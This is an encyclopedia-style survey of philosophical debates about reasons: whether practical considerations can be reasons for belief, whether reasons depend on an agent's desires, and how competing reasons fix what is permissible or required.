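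Some philosophers deny that epistemic and practical reasons differ in how they balance. *Epistemic vs Practical Balancing of Reasons* (2021) argues that either practical reasons can also balance prohibitively or epistemic reasons never do. Schroeder suggests that balanced evidence creates a further reason to suspend judgment. Berker finds it mysterious that this further reason should always outweigh the reasons on either side, however strong they are.

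But actions can show a similar pattern. Suppose one of two bottles contains a pleasant drink and the other poison, and your evidence is evenly divided about which is which. You should drink from neither, because the risk of poison counts against each. The risk of error may likewise count against both belief and disbelief when your friends disagree about the books. The bribes create no such risk, since each pays out regardless of the number of books. This would explain the contrast without treating practical reasons for belief as reasons for action.

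### Reisner and Howard on conflicting reasons

In 2008, ten years before Berker's article, Andrew Reisner proposed a way to combine practical and evidential reasons. On his view, the evidence alone determines what you ought to believe unless the practical reasons exceed a certain threshold of strength, in which case only the practical reasons count. With thousands of lives at stake, they presumably exceed it, so on this view you ought to disbelieve that the dictator is evil.

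Berker's objection is easiest to see if we change the case. Suppose the evidence about the dictator is evenly divided, and he will execute the hostages only if you *believe* he is evil. You could save them either by disbelieving that he is evil or by suspending judgment. On Reisner's model the evidence no longer counts, so you may do either. But without the threat you ought to suspend judgment, and it would be strange if a penalty for believing he is evil made it acceptable to disbelieve it.

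Reisner also describes a version with two steps. You first weigh the evidence, and the attitude it supports receives a fixed, heavy weight. You then add this weight to the practical reasons. This gives the right answer when the evidence is evenly divided, but Berker finds a new problem. Imagine that the threat stays the same while the evidence changes:

- At first the evidence suggests that the dictator isn't evil, and you ought to disbelieve that he is.
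- Then it becomes evenly divided, and you ought to suspend judgment.
- Finally it shows that he is evil. The threat outweighs the weight now given to believing this, and nothing favours suspending judgment over disbelieving, so you may do either.

At the last step, gaining evidence that the dictator is evil has made it permissible to disbelieve that he is.

Christopher Howard (not the author of *Ambidextrous Reasons*) proposed a model in 2020 that avoids these results. If the practical reasons are above a very high threshold, they determine which attitudes are allowed, and the evidence then determines which of those you ought to have. Below the threshold, the order is reversed. In the changed case, the threat rules out believing that the dictator is evil. You ought to suspend judgment, because the evidence supports that better than disbelief, whether it is balanced or shows that he is evil.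 In the original case, only disbelief saves the hostages, so you ought to disbelieve.

Bradley (2023), in *Can we combine practical and epistemic reason?*, agrees that Howard's model escapes Berker's objections, but thinks it leaves out the strength of the evidence. In Bradley's example, Lazy Les and Earnest Eric both think there is a 20 per cent chance that God exists. Les has hardly looked into it, while Eric has done many studies. Bradley thinks it should take a bigger threat to justify Eric in becoming a believer, but a fixed threshold is the same for both. Bradley also thinks it should take more to justify moving to belief from atheism than from agnosticism.

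He suggests instead that the evidence fixes a starting point and practical reasons move you away from it. The practical reasons have to be stronger if the evidence is stronger or the distance is greater. This seems closer to how people weigh other reasons. Berker admits he can't rule out every way of combining the two kinds of reason. He argues only that the workable ones will be contrived, so a fairly natural model would greatly weaken his argument.

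### Explaining why you ought to believe

In *An Application of the Erotetic View*, Logins (2022) applies his two readings of "Why?" to belief and argues that evidentialists and pragmatists are each right about one kind of reason. Suppose thousands of hostages will live if you disbelieve that a dictator is evil. If someone wants an argument for disbelieving it, the hostages' lives are not a premise reason, because they do nothing to show that he isn't evil. But if you ought to disbelieve it and someone wants to know why you ought to, the lives are a good answer, which makes them an explaining reason.

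McCormick would object that reasoning about what to believe can include weighing pros and cons, including practical benefits. Logins replies that such weighing belongs to reasoning about whether to *get oneself* to believe something. Good reasoning towards a belief should correspond to a good argument for the thing believed. Otherwise, a bribe to believe a philosophical theory could be a good argument for it, even if the theory is that pragmatism is false.

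Logins's proposal connects the rationality of a belief with how a person reasons to it, so the athlete who follows the evidence is rational, as Kelly says. The benefit of confidence can still explain why she ought to be confident, as Rinard would want. Logins counts it as an advantage that he doesn't have to dismiss either judgement as a mistake.

The proposal is less helpful to someone who has to decide what to believe about the dictator. Logins says that explaining reasons and premise reasons never really conflict. If you don't yet know what you ought to believe, you have only premise reasons, whereas an observer who knows that you ought to disbelieve can cite the hostages' lives to explain why. But it can be true that you ought to do something even if you don't know it. Logins himself counts the fire that John hasn't noticed as a reason for John to check the building. If the hostages'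 lives make it the case that you ought to disbelieve, they do so while you are still deciding, and they conflict with the evidence then too.

This also depends on whether you ought to disbelieve in the first place. Logins makes this condition explicit in discussing Bernard Williams's example of a father who longs to believe that his son, who has almost certainly drowned, is alive. Logins says that if there is no sense in which the father ought to believe this, his misery isn't even an explaining reason to believe it. An evidentialist can likewise say that the lives explain why you ought to make yourself disbelieve that the dictator is evil, not why you ought to disbelieve it. A pragmatist will insist that you ought to disbelieve it. Logins's distinction doesn't settle who is right, so the dispute about reasons becomes a dispute about "ought".

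Logins replies that evidentialists must then explain why the lives seem to favour disbelief itself, which complicates their theory. But they can explain this by the close connection between having a belief and acquiring it, and Berker's argument gives this explanation independent support.

Bradley's work on context could make Logins's condition easier to meet. He holds that "ought" is always relative to a goal, much as "tall" is relative to a comparison class. Relative to the goal of having true beliefs, you ought to believe that the dictator is evil, and relative to the goal of saving lives, you ought to disbelieve it. Both claims can be true, and the fact that disbelief would save lives explains the second. An evidentialist could still reply that this fact is no more a reason for you to disbelieve than the benefit of being taller is a reason for a basketball player to be taller.

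Relative oughts also don't tell you what to believe when both goals matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "supreme perspective" for a standpoint with final authority over such conflicts. Some philosophers deny that there is one, and on their view there may be nothing more to find out. If there is one, and practical considerations can be reasons for belief, we still need to know how the evidence and the hostages' lives combine from that standpoint.

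## Whether reasons depend on what the agent wants

A bribe of $1,000 is a reason only for people who have some use for money. It is less clear whether the lives of a dictator's hostages are a reason only for people who care about the hostages. Internalists about reasons hold that a consideration can be a reason for someone to act only if it has the right connection to that person's motivation. Externalists hold that some reasons need no such connection, so the hostages' lives can be a reason even for someone who doesn't care about them and never would.

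### Williams's argument

Bernard Williams drew the distinction between internal and external reasons in 1979, in *Internal and external reasons*. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and still say so after learning that nothing he cares about could lead him to do it. They would then be claiming that he has an external reason. Williams suggests that all such claims are false or incoherent, or are misleading ways of saying something else, perhaps only that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

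Williams holds that someone has a reason to act only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to the action. These motivations include desires, loyalties, projects, values and patterns of emotion, and they need not be selfish.

Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs. If a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, his desire may explain why he mixes the petrol with tonic, but he has no reason to drink it. Besides finding means to ends, deliberation can involve fitting two plans into one day, deciding what would make an evening entertaining, or imagining an outcome vividly enough to start or stop wanting it. Williams sees no sharp line between this kind of thinking and inspiration or conversion, so it is sometimes unclear whether a person has a reason.

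Williams accepts an uncomfortable consequence of the view. Suppose someone needs medicine but has no interest in staying healthy, and neither true information nor further thought would change this. On this view, that person has no reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that we seldom know that someone is like this, and usually suspect that the person wants to be well at some level.

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, sets out the usual reading of Williams's argument, which goes roughly like this:

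1. A consideration is a reason for someone to act only if believing it could motivate them to act.
2. Believing it could motivate them only if something in their existing motivations could bring this about.
3. If a reason is external, nothing in their existing motivations could bring this about.
4. So there are no external reasons.

The first premise comes from the thought that people sometimes act for reasons, and that when they do, the reason helps to explain the action. Williams argues for the second premise by pointing out that an external reason is supposed to exist whatever the agent's motivations, so its existence alone can't explain what the agent does.

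An externalist might answer that *believing* in the reason explains the action. Owen could come to believe that family honour is a reason to enlist, and enlist because of it. Williams agrees, but says that Owen would then already have the relevant motivation, so he would have an internal reason. The externalist has to explain how Owen could reach this belief by deliberating correctly, rather than by being swayed by his family's stirring speeches. Correct deliberation would have to start from something Owen cares about, and nothing he cares about would lead him to this belief.

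Much of the criticism concerns the word "could". If it means "would, if the person were fully rational", many externalists accept the first premise but reject the second, because a person may fall short of full rationality by lacking some concern, such as concern for other people. Christine Korsgaard objected in 1986 that Williams's doubts about whether reason can motivate depend on a prior assumption about how little reason requires. John McDowell suggested that a person might come to appreciate a reason through something more like conversion than reasoning from existing motives.

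If "could" instead means "would, after sound deliberation from the person's present motivations", the second premise becomes much more plausible, but the first comes close to saying that all reasons are internal. An externalist can therefore reject at least one premise on either reading. If "motivations" covers only desires and similar states, Williams would also need to show that beliefs can't motivate anyone by themselves. This is a causal claim, and he offers no evidence for it.

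Finlay thinks Williams had a better argument in mind. On his reading, to believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you *would* act if you deliberated soundly. Nothing can explain an action independently of the agent's motivations, so there can't be external reasons. This version doesn't assume that only desires motivate, but it depends on its initial definition of a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a reason might instead explain why the action would be a good thing to do. Finlay's own value-based definition is of this sort.

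Williams also held that calling someone irrational for ignoring an external reason is "bluff". This is a fair complaint against the Wingraves if they make that charge, but an externalist doesn't have to make it. Scanlon uses "irrational" only for people who fail to respond to what they themselves take to be reasons. He would say that someone indifferent to the hostages is overlooking a reason but isn't being irrational.

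### When good deliberation would destroy the reason

People sometimes have reasons only because they are not thinking well. In Gary Watson's example, a squash player has just lost a match and is so angry that he might smash his opponent's face with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. That is a reason for him to stay where he is. But if he were fully rational, he wouldn't be enraged and would have no motive to stay away. A theory that ties reasons to what a fully rational person would be motivated to do therefore implies that he has no reason to stay away.

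Williams can deal with this case better than he may seem to. He asks what the actual player would conclude from sound deliberation, and a player who knows about his own temper can soundly conclude that he should keep his distance. The fire that John hasn't noticed is harder for Williams, because John's ignorance gives him a reason to check the building, and sound deliberation would begin by removing that ignorance.

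Michael Smith avoids the problem by treating the ideal version of the agent as an adviser rather than an example to follow. On his account, the player's reasons depend on what a fully rational version of him would want the *actual* player to do, and that adviser would tell him not to cross the court. Likewise, an informed version of John would want the uninformed John to check the building. As Matthew Bedke has emphasised, it remains puzzling why the ideal version would have desires about what the actual person does. The change also weakens Williams's case for internalism, because he started from the idea that people must be able to act for their reasons, which John can't do here.

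### Ronnie and Bradley

One can also defend the view that reasons depend on desires without claiming that reasons must be able to motivate. Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons* begins with Ronnie, who likes dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. There will be dancing at a party tonight. This is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away, and the difference must have something to do with their psychologies. According to the Humean theory, named loosely after David Hume, psychology explains *all* reasons in the way it explains Ronnie's.

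To justify generalising from this case, Schroeder argues that we learn what makes something a reason by comparing people who have that reason with people who don't. He draws an analogy with ancestry. If Eve is everyone's ancestor, studying her descendants won't show what makes someone her descendant, because there is nobody to contrast them with. Reasons that everyone shares are uninformative in the same way.

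This gives us grounds to study reasons that only some people have, but not all such reasons seem to depend on desires. If Ronnie had promised to go to the party and Bradley hadn't, their reasons would differ even if they liked dancing equally. Schroeder recognises this, and he needs separate arguments for using desires rather than promises as the model.

McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, quotes the definition that Schroeder eventually gives. A fact *R* is a reason for a person *X* to do *A* if and only if, for some *p*:

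- *X* has a desire whose object is *p*;
- the truth of *R* is part of what explains why *X*'s doing *A* promotes *p*.

Here *p* is that Ronnie dances, and *R* is that there will be dancing at the party. Promoting *p* means making it more likely than it would be if one did nothing. Ronnie's desire is a background condition and not part of his reason, so when he considers whether to go, he can think about the dancing and not about himself.

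Scanlon and Parfit would say that Ronnie has a reason to go because he would enjoy it, whether or not he now wants to. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) argues that they have no adequate account of such matters of taste without appealing to desires. On his view, a pleasure is just a feeling that one wants in the right way, so a reason based on enjoyment still depends on desire.

Another objection, from Jean Hampton, is that if desires give us reasons, they do so only because we have a more basic reason to do what we want, and that reason doesn't depend on any desire. Schroeder answers that to have a reason to do something is simply to have a desire that doing it would promote. No further reason is needed, just as no further fact is needed to make an unmarried man a bachelor.

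### Reasons everyone could share

If Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, including people who don't care about her. Schroeder suggests that helping Katie would promote some desire or other of any possible agent, though not necessarily the same desire for each. Everyone would then have the reason, and losing any particular desire wouldn't remove it.

To make this plausible, Schroeder has to set a very low standard for what counts as promoting a desire. He says that if you want to get home on time, you have a reason to do anything that might get you there on time. He also suggests that anyone with a desire has a reason to believe what is true, since any mistake could get in the way of satisfying it. If Mary wants new shoes, for example, a false belief about almost anything might eventually stop her from getting them.

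McPherson objects that false beliefs can help too. Suppose his keys are in the kitchen, but he wrongly thinks Amy has them. If he also wrongly thinks Amy is in the kitchen, he will go there and find his keys. Driving your car off a cliff also has some remote chance of getting you home on time. If such chances are enough to give someone a reason, everyone seems to have a reason to do nearly everything, and the fact that Katie needs help could be a reason to harm her as well as to help her.

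Schroeder's best defence is that a reason's weight need not match the strength of the desire behind it (Schroeder 2010, *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*). A reason to drive off a cliff may exist but weigh almost nothing, while a weak desire may underlie a weighty reason to help Katie. This makes the surplus of reasons easier to accept. However, Schroeder explains weight partly in terms of reasons that everyone shares, so he can't use weight to answer McPherson without first showing that everyone shares the reason to help Katie but not any reason to harm her.

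### Agony and Caligula

Parfit thought one argument refuted all desire-based theories, which he called subjectivism. We all have a reason to avoid future agony. But someone might have no present desire to avoid it, even after careful and informed deliberation. Subjectivism implies that this person has no such reason, so subjectivism is false. This argument is harder to resist than the parallel argument about morality, because few people deny that they have reason to avoid agony.

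Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that we have this reason to avoid agony but thinks subjectivists can explain it. Parfit held that a sensation counts as agony only if the person strongly dislikes it. He denied that this dislike is a desire, partly because we can dislike only sensations we are having now. Sobel replies that this shows only that disliking a pain differs from wanting not to be in pain. The dislike might still be another kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one, since people in agony know exactly what it is like.

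But the person will have the dislike only when the agony comes, and the reason to avoid it exists now. Sobel thinks subjectivists can count future attitudes as well as present ones. For example, they could hold that if you will have a reason to escape agony tomorrow, you have a reason today to prevent it. This gives the right result, but it also means that someone who doesn't care about tomorrow has to take tomorrow's reasons into account. Williams would not accept that. According to *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998), he holds that you have reason to give the distant future as much importance as the near future only if you happen to have that kind of prudential outlook.

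Sharon Street denies that everyone has the reason. In 2009 she defended a character Parfit had invented, a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a slightly painful one on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising her paper, describes one of her two interpretations of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets his choice on Tuesday. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then practically at war, which may be why he seems irrational.

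If he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday, it is unclear whether he is in agony at all by Parfit's definition. The post argues for a third reading, which Parfit's distinction between dislikes and desires allows. On this reading, the man intensely dislikes the pain on Tuesday but still has no desire to avoid it. Most people would probably say that he has a reason to take a painkiller.

Street applies the same view to an imaginary, ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and none of his values conflict. She accepts that he would have no reason to stop torturing people. She thinks this is less shocking than it sounds, since no real person is like him, and the rest of us would have every reason to stop him.

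Street also argues that externalists are in a worse position. If the truth about reasons is independent of what anyone values, then we, Caligula, and a man who values only counting blades of grass are like people holding different lottery tickets, and we have no grounds for thinking that ours is the winning one. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) replies that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how lotteries work, and that nothing requires us to give every possible set of values equal odds of being correct. This is a good answer to the argument about odds, but it doesn't answer Street's underlying worry, since we would be using our own values to decide that Caligula's are unlikely to be correct.

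Another post on the same blog, *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), suggests that Parfit's argument is more ambitious than it needs to be, because it counts against nihilists, who deny that there are any reasons, as much as against subjectivists. A more modest argument would target the reasons that subjectivists say people *do* have. If torturing a puppy would best satisfy Bob's desires, subjectivism implies that he has reason to torture it. Many people will find this harder to believe than the claim that he merely has no reason not to.

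### What any rational agent would want

Kantians agree with Williams that reasons must be able to motivate a rational agent, but they think rationality commits every agent to some of the same principles, whatever the agent already wants. If they are right, a fully coherent Caligula is impossible.

Korsgaard's version is a form of what Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call Kantian constructivism. On this view, no facts about reasons exist independently of the will. The principles of practical reason have authority over us because we commit ourselves to them whenever we act. Korsgaard argues that to act at all, rather than be moved by impulses, a person must follow stable principles that make up their identity, such as that of a parent or a citizen. She then argues that anyone who values such an identity must value their own humanity (the capacity to act on reasons) and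 must therefore value it in others too.

Caligula's defender can resist the last step, since Caligula might value his own power of choice but not anyone else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are shareable by nature, so his humanity can't give reasons only to him, but this is close to what the argument had to prove. David Enoch also asks why it matters whether one is an agent in Korsgaard's sense. Someone could instead be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent without accepting the same principles.

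Julia Markovits has more recently argued that immoral action is inconsistent. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, praises the clarity of her argument but thinks subjectivists can resist it.

Smith relies instead on agreement among fully rational people. On his account, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it in your actual circumstances. He expects that if everyone had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would all want the same things. Ronnie and Bradley can still have different reasons, because their tastes are part of their circumstances. A fully rational Bradley would want people who love dancing to go to the party.

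Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of reasons but denies that everyone's desires would converge if they were informed and coherent, since the result depends on the desires each person started with. Smith can't rule this out just by describing the process. Becoming informed and coherent wouldn't necessarily change Caligula's desires, unless being coherent already includes caring about other people.

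### Whether everyone has reason to be moral

Philosophers have worried about these theories largely because of what they imply about morality. Each of the following claims is attractive, but they are hard to combine:

1. People have a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire they have.
2. If it is wrong for someone to do something, that person has a reason not to do it.
3. Some actions are wrong for anyone, whatever they want.

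On the desire-based view, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of their desires. Moral rationalism is the claim that if an act is wrong for someone, they have a reason not to do it. Ordering a genocide was wrong for Hitler even if it served his desires and frustrated none of them. In that case, moral rationalism implies that he had a reason not to order it, but the desire-based view implies that he had none.

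In the 1970s, Philippa Foot gave up moral rationalism. She held that moral requirements apply to everyone but give reasons only to people who care about morality, much as the rules of etiquette apply even to people who don't care about etiquette. Gilbert Harman gave up the third claim, holding that moral requirements bind only people who have implicitly agreed to them. John Mackie also rejected the third claim, but because he thought nothing is wrong at all. He held that moral claims essentially imply reasons for everyone, and concluded that they are all false.

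Externalists and Kantians reject the first claim. Schroeder tries to keep all three by arguing that everyone has some desire that doing the right thing would serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether this argument covers enough of morality. For instance, it isn't obvious that every possible set of desires supports keeping promises to people who can't retaliate.

The main argument for moral rationalism is that we blame people for acting wrongly, and it seems unfair to blame them if they had no reason to act differently. But we don't usually blame people for ignoring their reasons in other areas of life. We may pity or scorn someone who squanders their savings, for example, rather than blame them. So blame requires something more than ignoring a reason, and an internalist can suggest that this extra element, perhaps a cruel or indifferent character, is enough for blame by itself.

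Williams accepted the link between blame and reasons and argued that blame can create the missing reason. Most people want the respect of others, so blaming them gives them a motive to behave better. Blame may often work this way, but this account makes it a tool for influencing people. It also implies that there is less point in blaming someone the less they care what others think, which is hard to accept in Caligula's case.

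### Morality and self-interest

Even if everyone has *some* reason to do what morality requires, other reasons might outweigh it. Suppose an innocent man is in prison for a crime you committed. If you confess, he will go free and you will spend twenty years in his place. Morality presumably requires you to confess, but self-interest strongly favours silence.

Some philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, hold that we always have decisive reason to do what morality requires, and they again appeal to blame. If you had sufficient reason to stay silent, you could defend yourself by saying so, and it would be odd to blame you for a choice that your reasons fully supported. Portmore adds that morality considers how much the agent would lose, so it doesn't require every sacrifice that would do more good than harm. That makes conflicts rarer but doesn't remove this one, since few people would say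 that you may let an innocent man serve twenty years in prison to avoid serving them yourself.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick found it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view, so it is reasonable to aim at the good of all. But he also thought the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, so it is equally reasonable to be specially concerned with how one's own life goes. The view that reason supports both aims is his dualism of practical reason. The two would always agree if God rewarded virtue, but Sidgwick didn't think he could prove by ethical argument that God does. Where they conflict, reason can't settle which to follow, and some non-rational impulse has to decide.

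Williams would reject both halves of Sidgwick's dualism, because on his view neither impartial good nor one's own future automatically gives anyone a reason. Parfit kept a weaker version of the dualism. He thought we can compare impartial and self-interested reasons, but only roughly. In his view, we often have sufficient reason either to do what is impartially best or to do what is best for ourselves, but a small benefit to oneself doesn't justify allowing a disaster for others. This improves on Sidgwick's view, which seems to permit such a choice.

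David Copp goes further than Sidgwick. He holds that you ought morally to confess and ought prudentially to stay silent, and that there is no fact about what you ought to do all things considered. An overall verdict would require a supreme standard. If that standard ranks first only according to itself, it is no different from morality and self-interest, each of which can also rank first according to itself. If it ranks first according to some other standard, we have to ask what makes that other standard supreme.

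One can object that this regress would threaten any basic standard, including those of logic, and that we have to stop somewhere. Ruth Chang makes a different point, using lopsided cases. If you could save a stranger's life by giving up a trivial pleasure, it seems plain that you ought to do it, not just that you *morally* ought to. A pluralist like Copp can say that letting the stranger die is far worse by moral standards than losing the pleasure is by prudential ones. But that comparison needs a common scale, and the pluralist denies that there is one with any authority.

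## How reasons compete to settle what one may, must or ought to do

Reasons also conflict within a single standpoint such as morality, as when someone who has promised to meet a friend comes across an injured stranger who needs help. A reason's *weight* is how much it directly matters to an option's deontic status, which is whether the option is permissible, required or forbidden. A theory of weighing reasons is meant to explain how the weights on each side determine that status.

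### Comparing options in pairs

On the standard principle, an option is permissible if and only if the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative. It is required when it is the only permissible option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this principle Monist Pairwise Permissibility. "Monist" means that each reason has a single weight, and "pairwise" means that each option is compared with its alternatives one at a time.

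Suppose you have a job and two offers from elsewhere. You may stay if neither the reasons for taking the first offer nor the reasons for taking the second outweigh the reasons for staying. If the reasons for staying outweigh both, you must stay.

The result can depend on how one describes the options. Professor Procrastinate, a character in a much-discussed example, is invited to review a book. He is one of the few people qualified to do it, he has the time, and he promised the editor he would take the next review offered. It seems he should accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which suggests that he shouldn't accept. The puzzle is how it can be permissible to accept and write the review, but not to accept.

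Some philosophers answer that reasons compete only between fully specified options. The professor has three: to accept and write the review, to accept and not write it, and to decline. A less specific option, such as accepting, is permissible if and only if some permissible fully specified option includes it. So if he may accept and write the review, he may accept. This view, called maximalism, removes the apparent contradiction but leaves open whether accepting and writing is permissible for someone who predictably won't write.

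Stephen White worries more generally that the standard principle demands too much. Whenever you spend money on yourself, you could have used it to relieve the suffering of very poor people. On the standard principle, the purchase is permissible only if the reasons to give the money away don't outweigh your reasons for buying, which is hard to believe of most purchases.

### Why exact ties are not enough

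Suppose a child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child but be severely burned, or you can stand by. Most people think both options are permissible. If one weight must be greater than, less than or equal to another, the standard principle makes both permissible only when the reasons for each are exactly equal in weight.

But a tie breaks as soon as either side changes. If two reasons each have a weight of 5 and one rises to 5.001, it outweighs the other. Now suppose the child is holding a small dog, which you would also save. You have slightly more reason to go in, but it would be strange if the dog made it your duty to accept the burns.

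Exact ties should also be rare, while choices with several permissible options are common. Right now you could probably read, wash the dishes, exercise or give money to charity without doing anything wrong. The reasons for all these things are very unlikely to weigh exactly the same.

The standard principle is easier to defend for belief. Many philosophers hold that a given body of evidence permits at most one attitude towards a claim. If they are right, there are no choices between permissible attitudes for the principle to explain.

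### Chang on parity

Ruth Chang denies that two things we can compare must be either equal or such that one is better. Chang (2023), in *How To Make Hard Choices*, recalls leaving college unable to choose between a career in philosophy and one in law. She drew a line down a yellow pad, listed the reasons for and against each, and wished that someone would send her a film of her life in either career. But she doesn't think ignorance is what makes such choices hard. Her alternative explanation rests on the small-improvement argument, which goes like this for the two careers:

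1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. If they were exactly equally good, an extra $100 a year in the philosophy career would make it better than the law career.
3. An extra $100 a year would not make it better than the law career.
4. So the careers are not exactly equally good.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that the careers are *on a par* rather than incomparable. Neither is better and they are not exactly equal, but they can still be compared. She supports this with the chaining argument. A miserable philosophy career is clearly worse than a good law career, so those two are comparable. If we improve the philosophy career in small steps until it is the one you are considering, it is hard to believe that any one step could make the two careers incomparable. The weakness of this argument is that similar reasoning seems to show that removing one grain at a time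 never turns a heap of sand into something else.

Comparability matters to Chang because she holds, in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012), that a choice is justified by how the alternatives compare with respect to what matters in that situation. If the two careers were incomparable, no such relation would hold between them, so no choice between them would be justified.

Parity explains why several options can remain permissible after one of them is slightly improved. Suppose the only way to save five lives is to beat up an innocent man, Jerry. If the reason to respect Jerry's rights and the reason to save the five are on a par, neither outweighs the other, and the standard principle permits both options. If beating him up would save six people, the reasons may well still be on a par. The larger the improvements that leave reasons on a par, the more often two options will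 both be permissible.

An opponent can deny that there is a fourth relation. Perhaps one career is better, but you can't tell which, and an extra $100 isn't enough to remove your doubt. That is plausible for careers, since nobody knows how they will turn out, but less plausible for a cup of tea and a cup of coffee that you have just tasted, where a slightly better coffee still may not settle which you prefer. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reject parity partly because of how comparative words work in English. Miriam Schoenfield objects that parity conflicts with standard decision theory, which usually assumes that an agent's preferences can rank any two options.

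Even if parity exists, it doesn't seem to explain how standing by during the fire could be permissible. Parity helps when neither option is better, but saving the child is better than standing by, which is why we admire people who do it. There is then presumably more reason to save the child, and so the standard principle forbids standing by.

Parfit's rough comparisons between impartial and self-interested reasons suggest a reply. Saving the child might be morally better, but on a par with standing by once we include your reasons to protect yourself. Daniel Muñoz points out in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* that we then can't say the rescue is better overall. The account also makes standing by permissible all things considered, but doesn't explain why *morality* permits it. Dale Dorsey accepts that standing by is morally wrong and looks for another sense in which it is permissible.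 This is a serious drawback, since few people would say that morality obliges everyone to accept severe burns.

Muñoz uses a case of Joe Horton's to test the idea that an option is permissible if it is good enough. A building is collapsing with two people inside. By letting your arms be crushed, you can hold open a small gap and save one of them, or a larger gap and save both. You may presumably do nothing, but if you do sacrifice your arms, it would be wrong to save only one person. A single cut-off for what is good enough can't forbid saving one person while permitting doing nothing, which is worse. We still need to explain why doing nothing is permissible, and the obvious answer is that it saves your arms.

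### Justifying and requiring weight

Joshua Gert argues that reasons have two kinds of weight. A reason's *justifying weight* is how good it is at making the option it supports permissible. Its *requiring weight* is how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. A review of his 2004 book *Brute Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says his essential point is that a stronger justification for an action never by itself makes the action required.

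Gert first applied the distinction to rationality. Walking into a fire is normally irrational, but it can be rational to do so to save a child inside. Someone who stays outside need not be irrational, however badly we think of them. On Gert's view, the good of others can justify great sacrifices without rationally requiring them.

Philosophers who apply the distinction to morality usually say the reverse about self-interest. You may spend money on a meal out even if it could have fed five hungry children, so your enjoyment has considerable moral justifying weight. But it has little requiring weight, because you aren't morally required to go out even if the money would otherwise feed only one child.

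Gert's *Requiring and justifying* argues that theories with a single kind of weight have trouble comparing reasons. In the case of the fire, one might say that the child's life and your burns weigh roughly the same, since you may act on either. But you might also be free to refuse the burns if two children were inside. Two lives would then weigh roughly the same as your burns, and so, it seems, roughly the same as one life. With two kinds of weight, we can say that two lives weigh more than one, and that avoiding the burns has enough justifying weight to make refusing permissible in both cases.

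The revised principle, Pluralist Pairwise Permissibility, is that an option is permissible just when its justifying weight is not outweighed by the requiring weight of any alternative. As before, it is required when it is the only permissible option. Suppose we give your reason to avoid the burns 500 units of justifying weight but only 5 of requiring weight, or 500/5 for short, and give the reason to save the child 100/100. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the principle works:

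- Standing by is permissible, because its justifying weight of 500 is greater than the rescue's requiring weight of 100.
- The rescue is permissible, because its justifying weight of 100 is greater than the requiring weight of 5 for standing by.

If saving the dog as well raises the rescue to 101/101, both options are still permissible. The rescue becomes a duty only when its requiring weight exceeds 500. If each child counts for 100 and the weights add up, you would have to go in for six children but not for five. The exact number is arbitrary, but there is plausibly some such limit.

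Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, compares the two kinds of weight to opposing forces. An option's justifying weight pushes it towards being permissible, and the alternative's requiring weight pushes it towards being impermissible. Since each option needs its own comparison, Tucker replaces the usual single pair of scales with two. This allows for moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. If two options each have a justifying weight of 10 and a requiring weight of 50, both are impermissible, because each one's justifying weight is less than the other's requiring weight. A single pair of scales can't represent this, because one side goes down only if the other goes up. Tucker argues only that a theory of weighing shouldn't rule out dilemmas in advance, not that they exist.

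He thinks everyone should accept the distinction, since making an option permissible is a different role from making its alternatives impermissible. The controversial claim is that a reason can play one role much better than the other. Shelly Kagan finds it hard to imagine a reason that justifies without requiring anything. In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) replies that it is easy to understand how something could play one role without the other. This shows that such reasons are conceivable, but examples like the fire are needed to show that they exist.

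The distinction is less helpful with Chang's two careers. If self-interested reasons had little requiring weight even from the standpoint of your own interests, you could sensibly choose a law career over a philosophy career that would make you far happier. Parity handles this case better, since a large improvement can break it and a small one may not. Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* defends the two kinds of weight but counts small improvements among the most important objections to them. One could also accept both ideas, using parity for choices like the careers and the two weights for choices like the fire.

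### The fire and the promise

A case by Frances Kamm adds a third option to the fire example. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see the burning building with the child inside. You can stand by and watch, save the child but suffer severe burns, or go on to the café and keep your promise.

The options produce a puzzling pattern when compared in pairs. You may stand by rather than save the child, because of the burns. You may save the child rather than keep the promise, because a life matters more than a meeting in a café. But you may not stand by rather than keep the promise, since you would be breaking your word just to stand in the street. This is puzzling because one might expect the first two permissions to imply that you may.

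If each reason has one fixed weight, this seems impossible. Suppose the child's life weighs 100 and the promise 25. Standing by must weigh at least 100, or it would lose to the rescue. But it must weigh less than 25, because it loses to the promise.

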